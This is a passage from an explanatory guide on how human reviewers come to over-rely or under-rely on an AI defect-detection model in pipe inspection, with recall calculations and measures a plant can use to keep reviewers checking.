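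Vigilance, the intensity of mental processing, gaze patterns and the efficiency of visual scanning could all affect performance, but which of them mattered depended on whether people had AI assistance. The gaze patterns linked to a higher chance of missing critical information also differed with and without AI. Inspectors with good habits for unaided work therefore can't assume that the same habits suit work with a model. The results describe warning signs of a miss but don't include a recall figure that the example site could use.

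*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) asked people to find visual defects in games. AI assistance improved detection, including when defects were subtle or a scene contained several, but accuracy fell significantly when the AI described a scene wrongly or misclassified a defect. Mistakes in game testing carry little risk, so participants had less reason to be careful than someone inspecting a pipe full of solvent.

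High stakes don't guarantee scepticism, however. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which participants monitored a signalling system that was right 70% of the time. Those in a high-risk version trusted the system more than others did, especially when busy, regardless of its reliability. They still divided their attention effectively between their tasks, so trusting it more did not stop them from checking. Surveying inspectors about their trust in a model would therefore tell a plant little about how carefully they check.

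Researchers writing about control rooms and nuclear safety work mostly rely on evidence from other fields. Stein, writing about the review of nuclear safety documents, acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because few organisations use AI there yet. Stein expects slow work to suffer less from time pressure and more from habituation, as reviewers who see months of correct outputs come to believe that checking is unnecessary. Inspection resembles this slow work, since reviewers may work with the same model for years. Most experiments last hours or days, so they can't confirm the prediction.

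Having several people check the model does not necessarily prevent over-reliance. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that automation had failed to flag. Two reviewers who see the model's output may both take the lack of a flag to mean that nothing is wrong.

### What over-reliance does to combined recall

The cost to a plant depends on how many of the model's misses its reviewers still find. Let m be the model's recall, and u the share of unmarked defects that reviewers find when they can see the model's marks. If reviewers accept every correct mark, the combined recall is

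R = m + (1 − m) × u

The drifted model at the example site marks 80% of the corroded sections, and people reading unaided find 85%. If reviewers check the unmarked photographs as well as they would without the model, and the corrosion there is no harder to see, they find 85% of the unmarked corrosion (u = 85%). The model and reviewers together then find 97%, the same as calculated for full manual inspection. If u is only 40%, they find 88% together. A u of 40% is plausible because it is roughly half the unaided rate, and marks also roughly halved what people found elsewhere in the 2004 mammography experiment.

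The pair does no better than people alone when R equals their unaided recall, h:

u = (h − m) / (1 − m) = (0.85 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 25%

Below 25%, the plant would find more corrosion if it switched the model off.

| Unmarked corrosion that reviewers find (u) | Combined recall, healthy model (95%) | Combined recall, drifted model (80%) | Sections missed a week, healthy | Sections missed a week, drifted |
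|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 99.3% | 97% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 60% | 98% | 92% | 2 | 8 |
| 40% | 97% | 88% | 3 | 12 |
| 25% | 96.3% | 85% | 3.75 | 15 |
| 10% | 95.5% | 82% | 4.5 | 18 |

Careless checking does little harm while the model is working well. Even if reviewers find only a tenth of the corrosion the model leaves unmarked, they and the model together miss fewer than five sections a week and do much better than unaided readers. After the drift, they miss 18 with the same level of checking. A plant can therefore go years without any sign that its reviewers have stopped checking, and find out only when the model gets worse.

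The break-even point rises if reviewers also reject some correct marks. With a as the share of correctly marked defects that they accept, the formula becomes

R = m × a + (1 − m) × u

In the pathology experiment, the pathologists kept about 94% of the model's correct detections (a) and caught about 60% of the cases it missed (u). With the model's recall of 84.6%, this gives the observed combined recall of 88.8%. If they had checked every slide as well as they did unaided, and their misses had been independent of the model's, the formula would have given about 97%, so they achieved less than half of the possible gain. Most of the shortfall came from slides that were hard for both the pathologists and the model, and from correct predictions the pathologists rejected. Over-reliance caused only a small part of it.

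If reviewers at the example site also accept 94% of the correct marks, they need to find 49% of the unmarked corrosion, rather than 25%, to match people working alone. If they find 40% of it, combined recall is 83%, slightly worse than without the model.

These calculations apply once the plant counts on people to read the passed photographs, as in stages 1 and 2 of the sample switching rule. In normal operation, u is zero by design, so no reviewer is to blame.

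### Reliance when the data are unfamiliar

People may rely on a model more as it gets worse, which would add to the damage from drift. Lai and colleagues report that Chiang and Yin found people relied on a model more for data unlike its training data, where it performed worse. If reviewers in a plant did the same, they would check least on the newly painted lines.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, found mixed results. Participants predicted whether defendants in two datasets would reoffend, or guessed people's professions from short biographies. Some cases resembled the model's training data and others did not. For instance, a model trained on older defendants could be tested on younger ones.

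In the crime tasks, participants agreed with the model less on unfamiliar cases and accepted a smaller share of its wrong predictions. The drop in agreement is weak evidence on its own, because people who judge independently will agree less with a model that is wrong more often. The smaller share of wrong predictions accepted suggests that participants noticed something was wrong. With the biographies, overall agreement rose on unfamiliar cases even though the model was worse there. This fits Chiang and Yin's result, although overall agreement does not show whether people accepted more of the wrong predictions or more of the right ones.

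Liu and colleagues had expected people to handle unfamiliar cases better than a model. In the crime tasks, participants with AI help occasionally outperformed the model alone on such cases, but only slightly.

Neither result shows what inspectors would do. One possible explanation is that people rely more on a model when their own task gets harder. If so, blur would be more dangerous than a blue coating that confuses only the model, because a reviewer in doubt might accept the model's pass. This is conjecture, but a plant could test it by comparing what reviewers find in blurred photographs and in photographs of repainted surfaces, with and without the model's output.

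Lu and Yin (2021) report in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that when people do not learn whether a model's judgments were correct, they judge it by how often it agrees with them. At the example site, agreement hardly changes when the model drifts. Suppose a reviewer reads the 9,500 passed photographs, finds 85% of the corrosion and raises no false alarms. The reviewer disagrees with the healthy model on about four photographs a week and with the drifted model on 17. Agreement falls from 99.96% to 99.82%, a change too small to notice. Reviewers who overlook the same corrosion as the model would see even less change.

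Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. Experts adjusted their trust over time, while novices remained more prone to bias. Plant staff normally see a model's strengths first, because the plant releases it only after it has passed its tests.

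Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, examined what happens when the quality of advice drops partway through a task. The paper reanalyses five public studies with 1,074 participants. In one of them, on chess, the AI suddenly became less reliable. Liu normalises performance by its level before the change:

p(t) = q(t) / q₀

People's average performance score fell from 0.696 to 0.208 immediately after the change, about 30% of its earlier level. It later recovered to 0.328, or 47% of that level.

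The chess players had only ten trials after the change, so they adapted quickly by the standards of a plant, but they remained far below their earlier level. Part of the fall must come from losing good advice, so the figures do not measure over-reliance alone. The advice also worsened abruptly, and players could discover that it was poor within a few moves. At the example site, a reviewer who accepts a wrong pass receives no feedback unless somebody visits the pipe, so reviewers have little evidence that they need to adapt.

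### When rare checks are reasonable

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers treating a missed failure as proof of complacency. Someone who watches several instruments has limited attention, so they should check each one according to how often it fails and how serious a failure would be. They should check a very reliable instrument only occasionally, which means they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To prove complacency, researchers need to calculate how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

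This is a sound criticism of experiments that count only missed failures, including the one from 1993. Volunteers with a consistent system may have looked at the gauges about as often as it deserved. The objection also has force for pipe photographs, because the right amount of checking can be calculated. Reading one passed photograph is worthwhile if

p × u × L > c

where p is the chance that it shows corrosion, u the chance that the reviewer finds it, L the loss from a miss and c the cost of reading. At the example site, c is about 0.83 euros for one minute. With the healthy model, p is 5 in 9,500, and with the drifted model it is 20 in 9,500. If reviewers find 85% of the unmarked corrosion, reading pays when a miss costs more than about 1,860 euros while the model is healthy, and more than about 470 euros after the drift.

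A miss on a pipe with harmless contents costs 1,000 euros. If misses are spread evenly across the plant, a reviewer is right to skip photographs of these pipes until the model declines, but is checking too little from that day on. Nobody can tell the reviewer that p has quadrupled until the weekly audit shows it.

For pipes with hazardous contents, where a miss costs 11,000 euros, having people read the photographs is worth the expense even when the model is working well. By this calculation, people at the site should read those 3,000 photographs every week, which would take about 50 hours. Skipping them is not rational, however reliable the model has been. The calculation leaves out the cost of unnecessary visits to sound pipes, and including it would raise both thresholds.

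Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore still applies to how blame is assigned and what an experiment has to measure. It doesn't make a plant safer, because the pipe leaks whether the reviewer was careless or sensibly limiting their checks. It also applies less to bias than to complacency, because a reviewer who has seen the blistered paint has already made the effort of looking and saves almost nothing by ignoring it.

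Jovchevski and colleagues also limit bias to cases where contradictory evidence is available and the workload is reasonable. A reviewer who accepts the model's pass on a pipe whose corrosion is hidden under insulation is not biased, because the photographs don't show the corrosion. If two reviewers had to rush through all 10,000 photographs in a week, their misses would reflect the staffing more than their attitude to the model.

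### Evidence of under-reliance

People also reject good advice. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) discusses users who rely on an AI system less than its high stated accuracy warrants. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a system after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still outperforms them. The pathologists who overruled correct cancer predictions and the second readers who dismissed correct AI findings behaved similarly.

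Under-reliance matters most just after a plant announces that its model has declined. Suppose the reviewers at the example site become so suspicious that they ignore the model's marks and read every photograph for themselves. They find 85% of the corroded sections. Reviewers who accept the correct marks but find only 40% of the sections the model missed reach 88%. When the model has 80% recall, reviewers who distrust it completely therefore miss slightly more corroded sections than reviewers who are considerably complacent. Both groups fall well short of the 97% they could find by using the marks carefully.

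The same person can find it hard both to reject wrong advice and to accept correct advice. Liu reanalysed an experiment on judging art in which the participants who were best at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. A plant that tests its reviewers only on the model's mistakes would therefore select for people who reject the model's output indiscriminately, because they would score well on that test.

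Under-reliance adds to the losses from over-reliance, because rejecting a correct mark and overlooking an unmarked defect both lead to misses. The evidence shows that people don't always defer to machines, but it gives no reason to expect them to search unmarked photographs carefully. Someone can distrust a model's flags and still be glad to accept an unmarked photograph because it saves work.

What people say about a system is also a weak guide to how much they rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but still relied on it.

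### From volunteers to trained inspectors

The early experiments drew heavily on students and other volunteers with no professional stake in the result, so the over-reliance they found may be limited to beginners and of little concern for trained inspectors.

Experiments with professionals have answered much of this objection. Pilots shut down the wrong engine, and very experienced radiologists gave more than a third fewer correct ratings. In a study of 30 doctors reading heart traces, which Romeo and Conti also review, cardiology fellows and other doctors were both around 85% accurate, but when the automated diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell to 42% among the fellows and 27% among the other doctors.

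Expertise reduces over-reliance, but it appears to help less with errors of omission. Romeo and Conti call expertise the most critical protective factor, and cite an experiment with 210 nurses and doctors in which those with special training in wound care were less likely to accept false advice. According to the review, inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were more likely to accept a wrongly raised level of suspicion, while errors of omission were similar at every level of experience. Jovchevski and colleagues note that experienced pilots in a 1998 study were more prone to omissions than inexperienced ones. Since a missed defect is an omission, a plant shouldn't count on its inspectors' experience to prevent missed defects.

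Findings about doctors may not apply to industrial inspectors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* does not assume that results from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology apply directly to ultrasound, although all four are medical imaging, and pipe inspection differs from them even more. An inspector who reads 300 photographs of similar pipes in a day may also find it harder to stay alert than a radiologist, who knows that each image belongs to a patient.

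The model was wrong in 12 of Dratsch's last 40 cases, whereas the example site's drifted model misses one corroded section in every 475 photographs it passes. Frequent errors give participants more chances to become suspicious, so inspectors at a plant may check the model even less than participants did. But participants in a short test know it is research and are not responsible for a leak, which could make them less careful than inspectors. Existing studies don't show which effect is stronger.

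A plant can measure how much its own reviewers over-rely on the model. Staff remove the model's marks from photographs of known corrosion and mix these photographs into a larger set. One group of reviewers checks the set with the model's marks still on the other photographs, and a second group checks the same set with no marks at all. The difference in how much of the known corrosion the two groups find is the effect of the model on their checking. With 100 known-corrosion photographs per group, a fall from 85% without marks to 40% with them would be unmistakable, but a fall to 75% could still be due to chance.

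## Measures that keep people checking

A plant can make reviewers less dependent on the model by changing what they see, what they know about the model and what they are held accountable for. This matters whenever people inspect photographs that the model has already judged. At the example site, they do so during the fallback stages and the weekly practice. Researchers have tested few of these measures on real inspection work.

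### Recording one's own judgment first

The software can hide the model's output until the reviewer has recorded a judgment. It then shows the output, and the reviewer looks again if the judgment and the output differ. Reviewers can't treat a missing flag as a sign that the pipe is sound, because they don't yet know whether the model flagged it. The example site needs to work in this order anyway, to keep the old model's mistakes out of its training labels.

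In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this design and two related ones with 199 online participants, who swapped ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Participants either decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only on request. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Jovchevski and colleagues argue for similar measures on philosophical grounds, including "reflection machines" that prompt people to think before they accept an output.

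In stage 1, the site's reviewers read 2,400 photographs a week, including 420 of sound sections that the drifted model has flagged. If they pass nearly all of those 420, they disagree with the model about 400 times a week. At half a minute each, second looks at these disagreements take between three and four hours a week.

Reviewers can defeat the measure by recording "sound" every time and waiting for the model's answer. They may also abandon a correct finding after seeing that the model passed the photograph. The software should therefore keep the first judgment, and only an engineer should be able to withdraw a suspected defect.

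### Hidden known defects in the daily work

Staff can mix photographs of known corrosion into the week's work without telling reviewers which ones they are. A reviewer who has stopped searching carefully will overlook many of them, so staff will discover the problem within weeks instead of after a leak.

Many airports keep screeners checking with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport studied, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats.

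There is some evidence that the planted images also improve detection. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, research on the system found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted it than at those that had not. The two groups may have differed in other ways. Governments also keep the performance data secret, which makes the best settings hard to study.

The same paper describes four laboratory experiments in which students searched for a letter among similar letters. Planted targets increased the share of real targets they found, with hardly any false alarms. In the last experiment, with 81 students, the detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted displays. For the letter that appeared in the other 20%, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, students became no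 better at finding a letter that never appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking suggested that people look first at whatever resembles the planted targets. So if the example site plants only rust on grey pipes, it can't expect reviewers to get better at finding corrosion under a blue coating.

The site also can't plant defects as often as the researchers did. In the experiments, at least a quarter of all displays contained a real or planted target. If the site adds 40 photographs of corrosion to the 1,900 high-risk photographs that the drifted model passes each week, fewer than 3% will show corrosion. Reaching a quarter would take about 600 planted photographs a week. The site should therefore plant defects mainly to measure how many its reviewers catch, and treat any improvement in their detection as a bonus. After four weeks, it will have results for 160 planted photographs, enough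 to estimate a recall of 85% to within about five or six percentage points.

Planted photographs have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and 34% looked unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. At a plant, an old date stamp or a different camera could reveal a planted photograph. New photographs of corroded test pieces placed along the drone's route would be more convincing.

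Reading 40 extra photographs takes 40 minutes a week, and preparing them might take another two hours. The software must identify these photographs as planted before anyone sends an engineer to a pipe that doesn't need a visit. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recommends telling people immediately when they miss a planted target. Its evidence for this is weak, because the gain from planted targets did not differ significantly between students who received feedback and those who did not. Telling people at the end of the session, as in the weekly practice, is a reasonable compromise.

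### Highlighted image regions

Software can use a box or a coloured overlay, called a heatmap, to highlight the part of a photograph that most influenced the model's judgment. A reviewer can then see whether the model flagged rust or a shadow.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps with 48 workers at a Siemens factory. Each worker judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, using a model's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw heatmaps. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays in the same way.

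| Results of Senoner and colleagues | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Factory workers: wrong AI judgments overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Factory workers: correct AI judgments overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Radiologists: lung lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Radiologists: wrong AI judgments overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Radiologists: correct AI judgments overruled | 27.6% | 17.9% |

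The heatmaps clearly helped the factory workers and did not slow them down. But workers with heatmaps only matched the model alone, which found 92.9% of the defects, and workers with just the score did worse than the model. The experiment had no group without AI. The model's reported accuracy implies that only five of its 200 judgments were wrong, two of them missed defects, so the 96.9% figure depends on very few images. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the model's correct judgments but also more of its wrong ones.

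A highlight in the wrong place can do harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2024) reports two eye-tracking experiments on this in a simulated chocolate factory. In each, 30 volunteers looked for a fault in photographs of moulds holding 81 chocolate bars. In trials with AI, a message first told them whether a simulated AI system had found a fault, and in half of these trials the system could also draw a red box around the supposed fault. The message and any box were both correct 70% of the time. The table gives the error rates from the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see.

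| Share of wrong decisions | Message only | Message and box |
|---|---|---|
| System reports the fault, box is in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| System reports the fault, box is in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| System misses the fault, so there is no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| All photographs, including sound moulds | 24.3% | 12.5% |

Overall, the boxes halved the errors and cut the average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. When the box was in the wrong place, however, participants overlooked more than half of the faults. They searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6, and looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Müller and colleagues conclude that participants checked the bar in the box, found no fault and assumed that the system was wrong. They overruled a correct verdict because they had shortened their search, rather than because they trusted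 the system blindly. Participants also made more errors on faults that the system missed, but this increase could be due to chance.

The message alone also seems to have affected decisions. Without boxes, participants overlooked 43.1% of faults after the message "chocolate is okay" and about 30% after a message that reported a fault. This is another reason to hide the model's output at first, although the comparison doesn't separate the harm of a wrong message from the help of a right one.

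The volunteers were mostly young adults from a university's participant pool, two thirds of the moulds had a fault, and volunteers had less than five seconds for each decision. The Siemens experiment is closer to factory work, but its model was right on 97.5% of the images. Neither experiment shows how well highlights work when a once accurate model becomes less accurate. A drifted model may highlight a harmless stain beside the real corrosion, and it will usually highlight nothing on a photograph it wrongly passes.

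Most experiments also use tasks with a clear right answer. Müller points out in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* that many real decisions depend on subjective criteria. Deciding whether a patch of rust needs a visit is often subjective, and a highlight could make a borderline patch look more serious than it is.

### Displayed confidence

Reviewers could use a displayed confidence score to concentrate on the photographs with the lowest scores. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a confidence display with instructor pilots in a flight simulator, where an automated aid advised them on ice forming on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

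This works only if the score reflects how often the aid is right. Drift can break that link, as it did in Abbassi and colleagues' two factories. Suppose the example site's reviewers check only the 1,000 passed photographs with the lowest confidence. If haze has lowered the model's confidence, 16 of its 20 misses might be in that group, and reviewers who find 85% of them will catch about 14. If the model misjudges a blue coating with high confidence, the display will look just as trustworthy, but perhaps only three misses will be in the group, and reviewers will catch two or three.

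Displaying the model's score takes almost no extra work, since most models already produce one. A site that shows the score in normal operation should remove it from reviewers' screens as soon as a warning starts stage 1.

### Training on the model's errors

Training can show reviewers which mistakes the model makes. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested such training with 24 participants who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process control system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but the training did not reliably prevent them from following a wrong diagnosis.

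At the example site, a one-hour session could use 40 photographs that the model passed, 20 correctly and 20 wrongly. Reviewers judge each one and then see what an engineer found at the pipe. The correctly passed photographs are necessary because people who see only mistakes may learn to reject everything. The main weakness is that reviewers practise on old errors. After repainting, they need examples of corrosion under the new paint, which engineers can supply only once they have found some.

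### Personal accountability

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick repeated their simulated flight task and told some students they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. What people are accountable for matters, so a plant that praises reviewers for reading quickly could see more errors.

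Monitoring people has a more limited effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment in which video recording improved detection overall, but people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

Making reviewers accountable costs little to introduce, but a reviewer who fears blame for a missed leak may report every doubtful stain. If false alarms among the high-risk photographs rise from 1% to 5%, engineers make about 75 more visits a week, which costs around 2,250 euros. The site should therefore assess reviewers on both misses and false alarms, using photographs with known answers.

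### Telling staff that the model is under suspicion

Reviewers can rarely tell from their own work that the model has become less accurate, because they still agree with it on almost every photograph. The shift supervisor should therefore tell them about a warning as soon as it starts stage 1, without waiting for proof of a decline.

None of the works cited here tested such a notice. Suspicion of the model can make reviewers ignore even its correct flags, so the notice should give instructions as well as a warning. For example, it could say that the model may be missing corrosion on repainted lines, that reviewers should search every photograph of those lines as if there were no model, and that engineers will still check every flag.

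The weekly test pieces alone produce a false warning in 4% of weeks, or about two a year. If the supervisor never withdraws a notice, reviewers will get used to working under suspicion and may stop paying attention to the notices. Each notice should have a date, a reason and a follow-up that announces the test results.

### The R4VR procedure

*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* combines several of these measures in a procedure for visual inspection. R4VR stands for reliability, validation and verification, which developers work through in that order and users in reverse.

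1. **Data collection:** Operators label images on the production line. Once there are five to ten images of each defect type, a first model suggests labels and operators correct them.
2. **Reliability, by developers:** They train at least two different models, add heatmaps and measure each model's uncertainty. In the paper's test, this meant running one image through a model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and seeing how much the results varied.
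3. **Validation, by developers:** They examine new images on which the models disagree, are too uncertain or respond to the wrong region. They correct the labels and retrain.
4. **Verification, by developers:** They specify the objects, brightness and production conditions for which the system is approved.
5. **Verification, by users:** When the product or the inspection settings change, users check whether the approval still applies. If it doesn't, they use a fallback such as manual inspection.
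6. **Validation, by users:** An operator judges every image that triggers a warning.
7. **Reliability, by users:** An operator regularly checks random images, for instance once per shift. Systematic errors send the system back to development.

The paper tested the technical steps on public photographs of steel surfaces. In the first round, the automatic warnings flagged 1,665 images, roughly a quarter of the test set. About 34% of these had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the unflagged images. After retraining with altered images, one model's accuracy rose from about 88% to about 97%, and the other's from about 85% to about 98%. With the final thresholds, only six misclassified images triggered no warning, which is the basis for the claim that fewer than 0.1% of images are misclassified and undetected. Two of the six showed defective steel.

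That figure assumes operators correct every error that triggers a warning. The combined system classified about 4% of the images wrongly. If operators corrected only 85% of these errors, about 0.7% of all images would remain wrong, several times the published figure. The developers had also used the same test images to find the models' weaknesses, which may make the result too favourable.

No operators took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether the warnings and heatmaps keep people checking. According to the paper, the system has not run in production, the method does not yet address long-term drift, and operator acceptance, speed and throughput remain open questions. If both models learned from photographs of grey pipes, they could also agree on a wrong judgment of a blue one, with high confidence. The random checks in step 7 would then be the main protection, but one check per shift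 would rarely find a defect as uncommon as those missed at the example site.

### Measuring over-reliance at a site

The overrule rate is the share of the model's judgments that reviewers change. To find out whether reviewers rely on the model too much, a plant has to calculate this rate separately for the model's correct and incorrect judgments. Good reviewers overrule most of the incorrect judgments and few of the correct ones.

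The plant needs photographs of both sound and corroded pipes whose condition engineers have confirmed. The next table uses 1,000 such photographs in each case.

| Constructed case | Wrong judgments overruled | Right judgments overruled | Overall overrule rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 48 of 60 (80%) | 52 of 940 (5.5%) | 10% |
| The model improves | 8 of 10 (80%) | 52 of 990 (5.3%) | 6% |
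| Reviewers reject fewer correct judgments | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 940 (1.3%) | 6% |
| Reviewers check less | 12 of 60 (20%) | 48 of 940 (5.1%) | 6% |
| The model declines and reviewers check less | 48 of 120 (40%) | 52 of 880 (5.9%) | 10% |

The overall rate falls from 10% to 6% in three of these cases, but only one of them is a problem. In the last case, the rate stays the same even though reviewers accept 72 wrong judgments instead of 12. A plant that tracks only the overall rate could mistake growing over-reliance for a better model, or fail to notice it.

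The site needs to count corrections of the model's misses separately from corrections of its false alarms, because reviewers who correct many false alarms can still overlook most of the corrosion the model missed. If reviewers correct few misses, that doesn't prove they rely too much on the model, since some corrosion is hard for anyone to see. To find out whether they do, the site has to compare reviewers who see the model's marks with reviewers who don't.

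With 60 wrong judgments, a measured rate of 80% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. The site should therefore combine several weeks of results before it draws conclusions about the team, and a longer period for a single reviewer.

### What a small team can afford

Only heatmaps and planted defects are supported by evidence from people doing their usual inspection work, at the Siemens factory and at airports. The evidence for displayed confidence comes from professional pilots in a simulator. Experiments with students, online workers or other volunteers support recording one's own judgment first, training on errors, and accountability. Notices of suspicion are supported only by reasoning.

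With two reviewers in stage 1, the example site should hide the model's output until they have recorded their own judgment, plant 40 known defects a week and announce every warning at once. Hiding the output can't prevent reviewers from recording "sound" without looking, but the planted defects show whether they are doing so. Reviewers should see heatmaps only at the second look, when the heatmaps can help them understand a flag without narrowing their first search. Reading 2,400 photographs takes 40 hours a week, and the second looks and planted photographs add four to five hours. This fits within the two reviewers' 50 hours of reading time, but someone else has to prepare the planted photographs.
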